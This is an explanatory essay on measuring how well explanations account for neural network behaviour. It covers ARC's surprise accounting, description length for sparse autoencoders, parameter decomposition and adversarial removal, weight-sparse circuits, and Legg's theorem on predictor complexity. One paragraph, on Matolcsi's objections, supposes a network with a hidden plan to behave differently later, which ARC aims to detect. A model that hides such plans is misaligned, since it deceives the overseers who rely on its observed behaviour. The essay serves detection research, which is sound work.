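The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, meaning the places where something worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but we can add them because both terms are in bits.

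### A circuit that is always true

The Center's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. Seven gates, each an AND or an OR, combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one value remains. A second tree of seven gates does the same with those eight inputs, and a final gate joins the two trees. Some wires have a NOT gate, which reverses the value. The arrangement looks random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

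With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

The first step is to note that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which leaves log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise for each output, or 106.25 bits over all the outputs. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

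Next, we compare the NOT gates in the two trees. Of the fifteen pairs of corresponding wires, the eight next to the inputs each have a NOT gate on exactly one wire. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe, and it means that the trees start from opposite values.

Some of that opposition survives the gates. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are still always opposite, because "a and b" is false exactly when "not a, or not b" is true. If both gates are of the same type, their outputs agree for half of the combinations, so the correlation disappears. We haven't yet looked at the types, so on average the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final OR gives FALSE only if both of its inputs are FALSE, which now has probability ¼ × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The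 probability of TRUE is therefore 0.78125, and the total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 107.17 bits.

This step adds 15 bits to the proof and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so it hardly helps by itself. We can then notice that wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds seven more bits to the proof, one for each pair of gates. The second tree is therefore the negation of the first, and a statement or its negation is always true. No surprise remains about the outputs, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

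The minimum description length principle, applied to the circuit's outputs, would choose the rule "always TRUE". It takes a few bits and needs no corrections, but it only restates what we wanted to explain. Under surprise accounting, the total stays at 256 bits, because this explanation relies on 256 facts that each had an even chance of being false.

MDL would do better if the data were the circuit's wiring instead of its outputs. The types of the gates and the positions of the NOT gates amount to 45 yes/no choices. Once we know the pattern, 22 of them determine the rest. For a circuit this small, stating the pattern might take more than the 23 bits saved, but for a larger one the pattern would save more bits than it takes to state.

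### When to stop looking

The Center's stopping rule compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking one circuit in 2²³, for example, is 23 bits of optimisation. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose the first tree at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two with an OR, which fixed 23 yes/no choices. The designer concluded that no structure was left to find, unless the construction was accidentally redundant.

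It was redundant, and there is an explanation with about half the surprise. In any circuit of this kind, we can move all the NOT gates back to the inputs, swapping ANDs and ORs where necessary. This always works, so it adds no surprise. The two starting values in each of the eight pairs are opposite, which adds 8 bits. At least one gate in each pair of gates is an OR. Three out of four random pairs meet this condition, so it adds only 0.415 bits per pair, or 2.9 bits in all.

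It follows that at least one of any two corresponding wires is TRUE. This holds at the inputs. If it holds for the wires entering a pair of gates, and the OR gate outputs FALSE, then both of the OR gate's inputs are FALSE, so both inputs to the other gate are TRUE, and so is its output. With one bit for the final OR, the total is 11.9 bits, so at least one random circuit in about 3,800 is always TRUE. The designer fixed more than the behaviour required, so to apply the stopping rule we need to know how much optimisation was necessary, not only how much took place.

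The rule does give a sensible result for memorisation. Suppose a network has learned the answers to a thousand yes/no questions, and the answers are as irregular as coin tosses. Getting them all right takes about 1,000 bits of optimisation, and a lookup table of the answers has a total surprise of 1,000 bits, so the table is a good enough explanation. If the answers instead had some regularity that the network had learned, an explanation that used it could have a lower total surprise.

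The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the method to trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network has ten weights, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation divides the possible inputs into regions where the output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights uses 14 bits, and comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions uses another 4. In the last two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits, for a total of 40.

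The Center considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation used to select the network. It thinks this is plausible for the ten-weight network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it has not separately measured the optimisation. The optimisation can be no greater than the number of bits in the weights. This limit rules out a region-by-region explanation of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the limit.

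Researchers at the Center have more or less understood a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. They worked out what five of the larger network's sixteen hidden neurons do, and used what they learned to build a better network by hand. They still couldn't use it to estimate the original network's accuracy well.

### What fixes the probabilities

The number of bits of surprise depends on what we expected. The figure of 23 bits assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If we instead expected nine gates in ten to be ORs, noticing an OR at the end would add only 0.15 bits. But we would expect two gates to differ in type only 18% of the time, so noticing that a pair differs would add 2.5 bits, and the same explanation would total 32.5 bits.

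We also have to decide which steps to count. In *AlgZoo*, the Center doesn't count rewriting a network in an equivalent standard form, and the 11.9-bit explanation relies on the same allowance. The choice of which patterns to look for isn't counted either. Someone who tried a thousand kinds of pattern before finding one that held should be less impressed by it than someone who found it on the first try.

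The starting figure of 256 bits has a similar problem. It treats the outputs as 256 separate coin tosses, although only 45 choices determine the whole circuit. Someone who could consider all the possible circuits at once would know that at least one in 3,800 is always TRUE, and would be at most 11.9 bits surprised before looking at any gates. The 256 bits are the surprise of an observer who can't do that calculation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) treats the relevant probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, about which reasonable people may disagree.

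Surprise is therefore no more objective than description length, since it depends on which expectations we choose beforehand, just as description length depends on which language we choose. Large differences are still fairly reliable. For example, the explanation that uses every gate would score better than the one that uses only the final OR under most reasonable expectations. But we can't conclude much from a difference as small as the one between 107.25 and 107.17.

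### Explanations longer than the system

An explanation of a system sometimes needs to be longer than the system itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an example from the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and a fixed rule updates it according to its neighbours. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules. But a correlation between distant cells may arise because a certain pattern keeps forming and travelling across the grid. If the pattern has 250 cells, writing it down takes up to 250 bits, more than the rules need.

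This doesn't contradict the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. The rules and an instruction to search for the cause of the correlation are a short description of the pattern, but like the short program for perfect chess, they leave the whole search to the reader. The explanation is longer because it contains the result of that search.

An explanation of some of a neural network's behaviour may similarly be longer than the network's weights. The Center nevertheless conjectures that, in general, finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model. For example, a travelling pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it forms often, so a search that uses as much computing power as the simulation should find it. The Center had found neither a clear counterexample to the conjecture nor a proof.

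In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center expects that algorithms rather than people would use these explanations, and that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Low total surprise is therefore evidence that an explanation accounts for the behaviour, but not that anyone can follow it.

### Results since 2025

The Center now mostly judges an explanation by how well it helps to predict a network's average output. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that, for any network M with weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, from which an estimator G can do at least as well. In its first form, the conjecture requires that

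(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)],

in about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from sampling that many.

As it stands, π could simply state the average. To prevent this, the Center gives the network a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires the estimates to be good on average over the values of that input. It also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term that nobody has defined exactly. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose it tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on each, but the network's known structure gives no reason to expect an average other than zero. The estimate should then be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

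The clearest success is with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how its mean, variances and some finer properties change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The paper also proves that, for networks of width n with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling.

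These networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had no learned structure to explain, and the method needs no explanation π. It tests the default assumption in a heuristic explanation but not the part that points out structure. Such methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center to improve them. The Center says that merely matching sampling on the trained network with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough.

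*A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. Its best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compression, related to the set-based descriptions in Kolmogorov's structure function. An explanation of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with a short, very slow one that repeats the whole training and continuing with longer programs that run faster.

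It also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that it still works, but nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled like this might have a short explanation that no one could recover from its weights. The Center proposes to address this by watching the network during training and recording the structure as it forms.

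David Matolcsi, formerly a researcher at the Center, has published a series of posts on the obstacles to its programme. One objection in the discussion around them concerns what an explanation of limited length should cover. If it only has to explain why a network performs well in training, there is no reason to include a tendency that doesn't affect that performance, such as a hidden plan to behave differently later. But the Center wants to use explanations to detect misbehaviour, so that tendency may be the most important part. Requiring the explanation to cover everything the network might do would leave no obvious limit to its length.

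The programme depends on good explanations existing and on their being feasible to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, writes that every regularity in a computation very likely has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible below 50%. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

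## Counting the parts of a network that an explanation uses

There is no settled theory of surprise yet, so researchers who explain trained networks usually write search programs that try to reduce a count of parts, such as active dictionary items, pieces of weight matrices or single connections. A count is easy to compute, but how well it tracks description length depends on what each part contains.

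### Charging for the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to reconstruct a network's activity accurately from a small number of dictionary items. If this is the only objective, the best possible dictionary is just a lookup table, with a separate item for every state the network enters. One active item is then always enough to reconstruct the activity.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, prevent this by treating the autoencoder as a two-part code. A sender transmits the dictionary once. Then, for each token (a word or part of a word), the sender says which items are active and how strongly. If L₀ items are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

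L₀ (B + log₂ D).

Their example was an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It had 25,000 items, of which 65 were active on a typical token. Each active item takes 14.6 bits to name and 7 bits to give its strength, so describing a token takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activity values at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activity.

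The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, or about 10⁶⁰² entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006. That is close to 1,405 because the formula leaves out the dictionary itself. They argue that the dictionary only has to be counted once, so its size becomes negligible with enough data. This is true of the real autoencoder, whose dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits, and the savings offset that after some 34,000 tokens, but no amount of data would offset a dictionary with 10⁶⁰² entries.

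The code can also be used to judge whether a new item is worth adding. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. A dictionary can have one item for each, or it can add a third for "A and B together" and use the other two only when one feature is present without the other. The third item always reduces the average number of active items, here from 0.2 to 0.19. But the average number of bits needed to specify which items are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954, so the item isn't worth adding by this measure. If A and B are each still present 10% of the time but occur together 5% of the time, the third item reduces the number of bits from 0.938 to 0.859 and is worth adding.

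Counting active items and counting bits also give different results for hierarchies. Suppose 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. With separate items for "bird" and "other animal", an average of 0.2 items are active per token and the description takes 0.938 bits. Now suppose one item means "animal" and a second, sent only when the first is on, means "the animal is a bird". An average of 0.3 items are then active, but the description takes only 0.922 bits. Optimising for sparsity alone would never produce the hierarchy, although most people would find it natural.

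Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared the code lengths. The widest, sparsest autoencoders had dictionary items that resembled whole digits from the data set, and the narrowest had small fragments. The shortest code came from an autoencoder of intermediate width, whose items looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small data set, and the researchers judged the items by eye.

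They require more than a short code for interpretability. A reader must also be able to understand each item without considering the others, because 25,000 items form more than 300 million pairs. A compressor that produced a shorter code by mixing the items together would fail this requirement.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes splitting to the training objective rather than to poor training. According to this theory, an item is stable if switching it off leaves the range of the others unchanged. "Animal" fails that condition, since switching it off rules out "bird". More reassuringly, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if a dictionary of M items, with K in use, describes sufficiently rich activity exactly, then no exact dictionary uses fewer than K, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M items uses at least 2K. The paper calls K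 the description length, though it counts items, not bits. The example with A and B isn't rich enough for the theorem, because the two features always appear at the same strength, so one fixed item can replace both.

In most networks nobody knows the correct dictionary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore built a small language model so that the output of each layer's neurons is a sum of eight vectors from a known list of 8,192. They trained an autoencoder on one layer and gave it the correct dictionary size and number of active items. Its items matched the true vectors with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The two methods had the same dictionary size and sparsity, so the formula above assigns them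 the same length even though the transcoder recovered the network's actual parts more accurately.

### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder describes a network's activity but not the weights that produce it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimum description length principle to the weights themselves. It splits them into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

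They measured simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its input and produces a single pattern in its output, scaled up or down. Any matrix is a sum of such matrices, and its rank is the smallest number that will do. The quantity to minimise for an input x is

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l}),

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is in use and 0 otherwise, and P_{c,l} is the part of that component in weight matrix l. In practice, they minimised a smooth approximation.

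The small valve network has 150 weights between its ten sensors and fifteen hidden units. The ten counting units all respond to the same total, so a single rank-one matrix covers them, while each of the five units that recognise exceptions needs its own. The full weight matrix is therefore the sum of six rank-one pieces. If no exception is the pattern with every sensor off, only the counting piece matters on 1,019 of the 1,024 patterns, and two pieces matter on each of the five exceptional patterns. Listing neurons would have given fifteen parts, ten of them nearly identical.

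Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks in this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents, allowing for up to 38,912. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

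A second network, trained alongside, estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token on a scale from 0 to 1, and training pushes these scores down. If a subcomponent scores 0, removing all or part of it should not change the output.

It also penalises subcomponents that matter often, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one thing. The researchers saw some that seemed to do two unrelated things, one when the input strongly matched their pattern and the other when it matched the reverse. Splitting such a subcomponent doesn't reduce the number in use, since one half or the other is needed every time. The extra penalty is roughly f log₂ f, where f is how often the subcomponent matters, so one that matters half the time adds a larger penalty than two that each matter a quarter of the time combined.

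Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by counting bits. Storing a subcomponent with b bits per number causes rounding errors proportional to 2^(−b), which do damage each time the subcomponent matters. If the damage grows as the square of the error, a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total damage the same. They say they chose the penalty largely because it worked in experiments, so the bit-counting argument is a motivation for it rather than a derivation.

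The resulting description of the model is rough. With only the subcomponents that scored above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her".

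When everything else was removed completely, six parts of the network were enough to predict "her". Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

That looks like a very good explanation, but it works only when the rest of the model is completely removed. The researchers then used a search program to choose which of the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents to leave in, wholly or partly, to do the most damage. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When they required the set to withstand such a search from the start, it grew to 150 subcomponents.

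| Subcomponents kept | Rest fully removed | Rest partly removed at random | Rest removed adversarially |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a reason for caution. They leave out subcomponents that favour other words, as well as subcomponents that suppress those words. Both omissions would count as improvements under a score based only on the correct answer.

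Testing whether the parts are necessary wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Removing one of the six from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so that subcomponent does matter. Random removal is also too weak a test, because a set of 14 subcomponents that the researchers selected to withstand it still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial removal. They think many published circuits probably have the same fault, because most methods for finding circuits switch off everything outside the circuit in one fixed way.

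The six parts are still useful to someone who only wants to know where the model gets "her" from, and they correspond almost exactly to the most influential members of the larger set. But they don't describe how the model reaches a probability of 0.586. That extra faithfulness requires 150 parts instead of six.

Explanations of different inputs share some of their subcomponents. For "The prince lost", the set that withstands adversarial removal has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the first sentence appear in it at the same positions, so together the two explanations use 215 subcomponents rather than 310. Such overlap could make a description of the whole model much shorter than a list of separate explanations.

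### A lookup table made of weights

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to cheat when the only test is to remove every irrelevant component at once. For each input, one can invent a component that produces the correct output and declare it the only one that matters for that input. One more component, which never matters, makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights. Every output is then correct and each input uses only one component, but the components have nothing to do with how the network works and can be constructed without looking inside it.

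For the valve policy, this would give 1,024 components, each setting the output unit to "open" or "closed" for one pattern. If only the component for the current pattern is on, the answer is always right. But if that component sets the output to "closed" and ten components that set it to "open" are also left on, the valve opens. The decomposition therefore fails when any combination of irrelevant components is allowed to stay on.

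Robustness also makes it possible to combine correct explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the model. If one set of components accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

In practice, robustness seems to prevent the splitting that affects autoencoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents available, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 items used nearly all of them.

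Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Networks can contain more circuits than they have neurons, although the idle circuits then cause a little interference. Most of this interference cancels out, but an adversary who removes only the circuits that push in one direction can leave enough of it to change the output. By that test every circuit matters on every input, so no short explanation exists. Small errors cause the same difficulty for compact proofs.

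As a compromise, the adversary must choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can exploit systematic faults but not the accidental noise in a single text. The decomposition still withstands only a limited search. The researchers measured how far the damaged model's predictions diverged from the original's. Giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability would score at most about 10.8 on this measure. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320.

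They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone might actually make when studying or editing the model, and requiring robustness to those. That seems sensible, but the size of the explanation then depends partly on its purpose. The figure of 150 comes from a four-step search and a particular penalty on the number of subcomponents. A stronger search would probably increase the number required, and a heavier penalty would reduce the number kept. So a count of parts means little unless we know which removals the explanation is robust to.

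### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that explanations of its behaviour will be short. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

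For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every neuron or channel outside it was frozen at its average value. They measured interpretability by counting the circuit's edges, each of which is one nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall quality of prediction.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At the opening mark, an early layer computes one value for whether the token is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

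A circuit for nested lists is better evidence that such explanations are true, because the researchers used it to predict new mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should fail to close long nested lists properly. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. The full model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

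These counts depend on starting from a task. The circuit for nested lists has four edges in its simplified form, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Someone who started from the network without knowing which task to look for would have to sort through all 283. They would have less to sort through for quotation marks, where the four main components have 41 edges and the circuit uses nine of them.

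A smaller circuit doesn't imply a shorter description of the whole network, either. Gao and colleagues found that making a network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But a description of the network also has to include the position of each nonzero weight, and each position takes about 3.3 more bits to specify when there are ten times as many possible positions.

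They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They also checked that removing a circuit ruins performance on its task, but the six subcomponents for "her" show that parts can be both sufficient and important without being the whole mechanism. It would be worth testing whether circuits in a sparse network survive adversarial removal better, as they may, because the excluded parts have fewer connections through which they could interfere.

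*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some support for counting single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a model on simple children's stories that is sparse in its activity instead of its weights. It has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability when all the others are set to zero, and removing those eleven leaves 20% of it. For 14 of 15 other examples, 50 neurons or fewer reached the same standard, and the median circuit had 12. These counts leave out the attention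 layers, which move information between words and stay in place throughout.

Both designs need extra resources to achieve sparsity. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their model and found that reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 without worsening predictions requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide. They tested this only on very small models.

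They also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. An explanation that lists 12 neurons in the sparse model is therefore very different from one that lists 12 neurons in a dense model.

### What the counts leave out

The parts also differ greatly in size between methods. A rank-one subcomponent in the 67-million-weight model contains either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. A neuron in the sparse-activity model has 512 weights.

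| Explanation | Parts | Numbers in those parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a quotation mark (Gao and colleagues) | 9 edges | 9, apart from biases |
| Predicting "eat" (Korznikov and colleagues) | 11 neurons | 5,632 |
| Predicting "her" (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 6 subcomponents | 18,432 |
| The same, robust to removal | 150 subcomponents | At least 230,400 if all are different |

The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a ranking of the methods. People also read labels rather than the numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each subcomponent in about eight words, so a reader of the larger explanation sees roughly 1,200 words and a diagram of the connections. That word count doesn't measure how well the labels predict when a part is active, and the researchers found several labels that missed part of what a subcomponent does.

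What counts as one part is also partly a choice. Subcomponents from different matrices may belong to one mechanism, so Bushnaq and colleagues group them by description length. For k groups, the cost is

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of times group i matters and rᵢ is its total rank. Naming a group costs log₂ k bits each time. The constant α sets the price of having to look at what is inside it. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that coincide half the time should merge if α is below about 6.6, and two that coincide 90% of the time should merge if α is below about 60. Nothing in the theory determines α, and the researchers say they didn't tune it carefully.

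Even with the parts fixed, counting them measures how many weights an explanation involves, not how complicated the computation is. Suppose we drop the valve network's exceptions and keep its ten counting units. One rank-one piece connects the sensors to these units, and another connects the units to the output. By changing only the numbers in the second piece, we can make the valve open for an odd number of sensors, for five or more, or for a set of totals chosen by coin tosses. There are 2,048 such rules, and all but the two that ignore the sensors use exactly two pieces. Rank therefore can't distinguish a rule we can state in five words from one we can only give by listing its totals.

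Those who developed these methods say much the same. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Bushnaq and colleagues write that what they want is a short description of the computation, whereas their method minimises the description of the weights that the computation uses. They say that the field lacks "a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent, and they have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best substitutes. (The compositional measure of Gauderis and colleagues has a term for the difficulty of interpreting each part, but nobody has measured it.)

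The diagram of 150 subcomponents is incomplete for the same reason. It shows how strongly each one influences the others on this sentence, but not the function that turns their inputs into an output, so nobody could calculate the probability of "her" from it without running the model. Much of the missing detail is in the neurons between the weight matrices, where the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active. If these interactions are mostly simple, the full explanation may not be much longer than the diagram. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but describe it as far from definitive.

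## Whether strong predictors have to be complex

A network whose parts interact in simple ways may have a short explanation. But some people suspect that very capable models can't have one, because good performance itself requires complexity. The nearest thing to a proof is in Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which showed that a program must be long if it can learn to predict every sequence up to a high complexity. This result is about the length of the predictor itself, unlike Rao's theorems, which concern how closely a short explanation can match a given model.

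### What it means to learn a sequence

Legg considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can print. The complexity of a sequence ω, written K(ω), is its Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the first n bits of a sequence, for any n, and always stops with a guess at the next bit. A predictor p *learns to predict* the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some m such that, for every n ≥ m,

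p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁.

The predictor may therefore make any finite number of mistakes, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last one. It also has unlimited time, memory and data, so a lower bound on the length of such predictors also applies to those with fewer resources.

Every computable sequence has a predictor only slightly longer than the shortest program that prints the sequence. The predictor counts the bits it has received, runs that program until it prints the next bit, and predicts that bit.

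### A sequence that defeats the predictor

No predictor learns every computable sequence. To find one that a predictor p can't learn, we ask p for its guess before it has seen anything and write down the opposite. We then show it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue in the same way:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

The predictor is wrong about every bit. Suppose it guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its second guess is 1, so the next bit is 0, which restores the tie. The same two steps then repeat, so the sequence is 101010…

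A program that prints the defeating sequence needs only p and a short loop that reverses p's guesses. So

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the same for all predictors.

Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence that p fails to learn can't be one of these, so its complexity is more than n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is more than n − c, which is Legg's main theorem.

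Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the construction, which is older than the theorem, to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning. It also works against predictors that give probabilities, because at each step we can choose a bit to which the predictor assigned a probability of no more than 50%. A weighted average of all computable predictors would do well on every computable sequence, because its total loss exceeds that of any predictor with weight w in the average by at most log₂(1/w) bits. But no program can calculate this average.

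Another way to avoid the need for complexity is to let a predictor abstain. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) describes prediction systems made up of laws, each of which lists the observations it forbids. A system predicts a bit only when its laws forbid the alternative. One such system is at least as precise as any other, up to a constant factor in the number of errors. However, we can never be sure that a law's list is complete, so this system isn't a predictor in Legg's sense.

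### How long is long enough

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n doesn't need to be much longer than n bits. Legg constructs one that contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print an endless sequence. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first program whose output matches the k bits so far and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, programs that stop printing can't reach k + 1 bits, and only programs that print the right sequence still match.

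The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting, much as the bits of Chaitin's omega can be used to determine which programs will never stop. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to write in a form that marks its own end. For n = 1,000, that is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed number for the procedure.

Nearly all of this predictor's length is therefore in one number, h. A reader can understand the method from the paragraph above without knowing h, but would need h to reproduce the predictions. The theorem gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest program that reproduces a predictor exactly, and an explanation that omits some details can be much shorter.

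Legg also proves that, beyond some n, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. If such a proof existed for a large n, a search program could go through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The search program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. It would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the main theorem. This argument assumes that the axioms don't prove false statements. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and language. The result applies only to this very broad guarantee, so it doesn't rule out proofs like those of Gross and colleagues about how a particular network performs on particular inputs.

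### From every sequence to the ones that occur

Legg extends the conclusion to agents that act for reward, because they must predict which actions will bring it. This is right for an agent that must do well in every environment up to some complexity. One such environment gives a point for each correct guess at the next bit of a sequence, so acting there is the same as predicting. Many tasks are much less demanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a player can avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. A player who follows the rules doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves.

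The theorem also requires success on *every* sequence up to complexity n. A predictor that fails on even one of them can be much shorter than n bits and still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros form a sequence with a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. Repeating the coin tosses forever gives a sequence that is about as complex, and a short program that looks for a repeating block will learn it, along with every other sequence that repeats.

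A predictor for real data doesn't need to handle every sequence. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if the labels in a data set are random, no classifier of limited size can do much better than guessing once there are enough examples. Almost all possible data sets are like this, but real ones are highly compressible, and data from unrelated fields seem to share some of their structure. When the researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, vision networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones.

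Some individual sequences require a long predictor. For any n, Legg constructs a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The construction combines all the shorter predictors into a single predictor that follows whichever of them has made the fewest mistakes so far, then takes a sequence that this combined predictor fails to learn.

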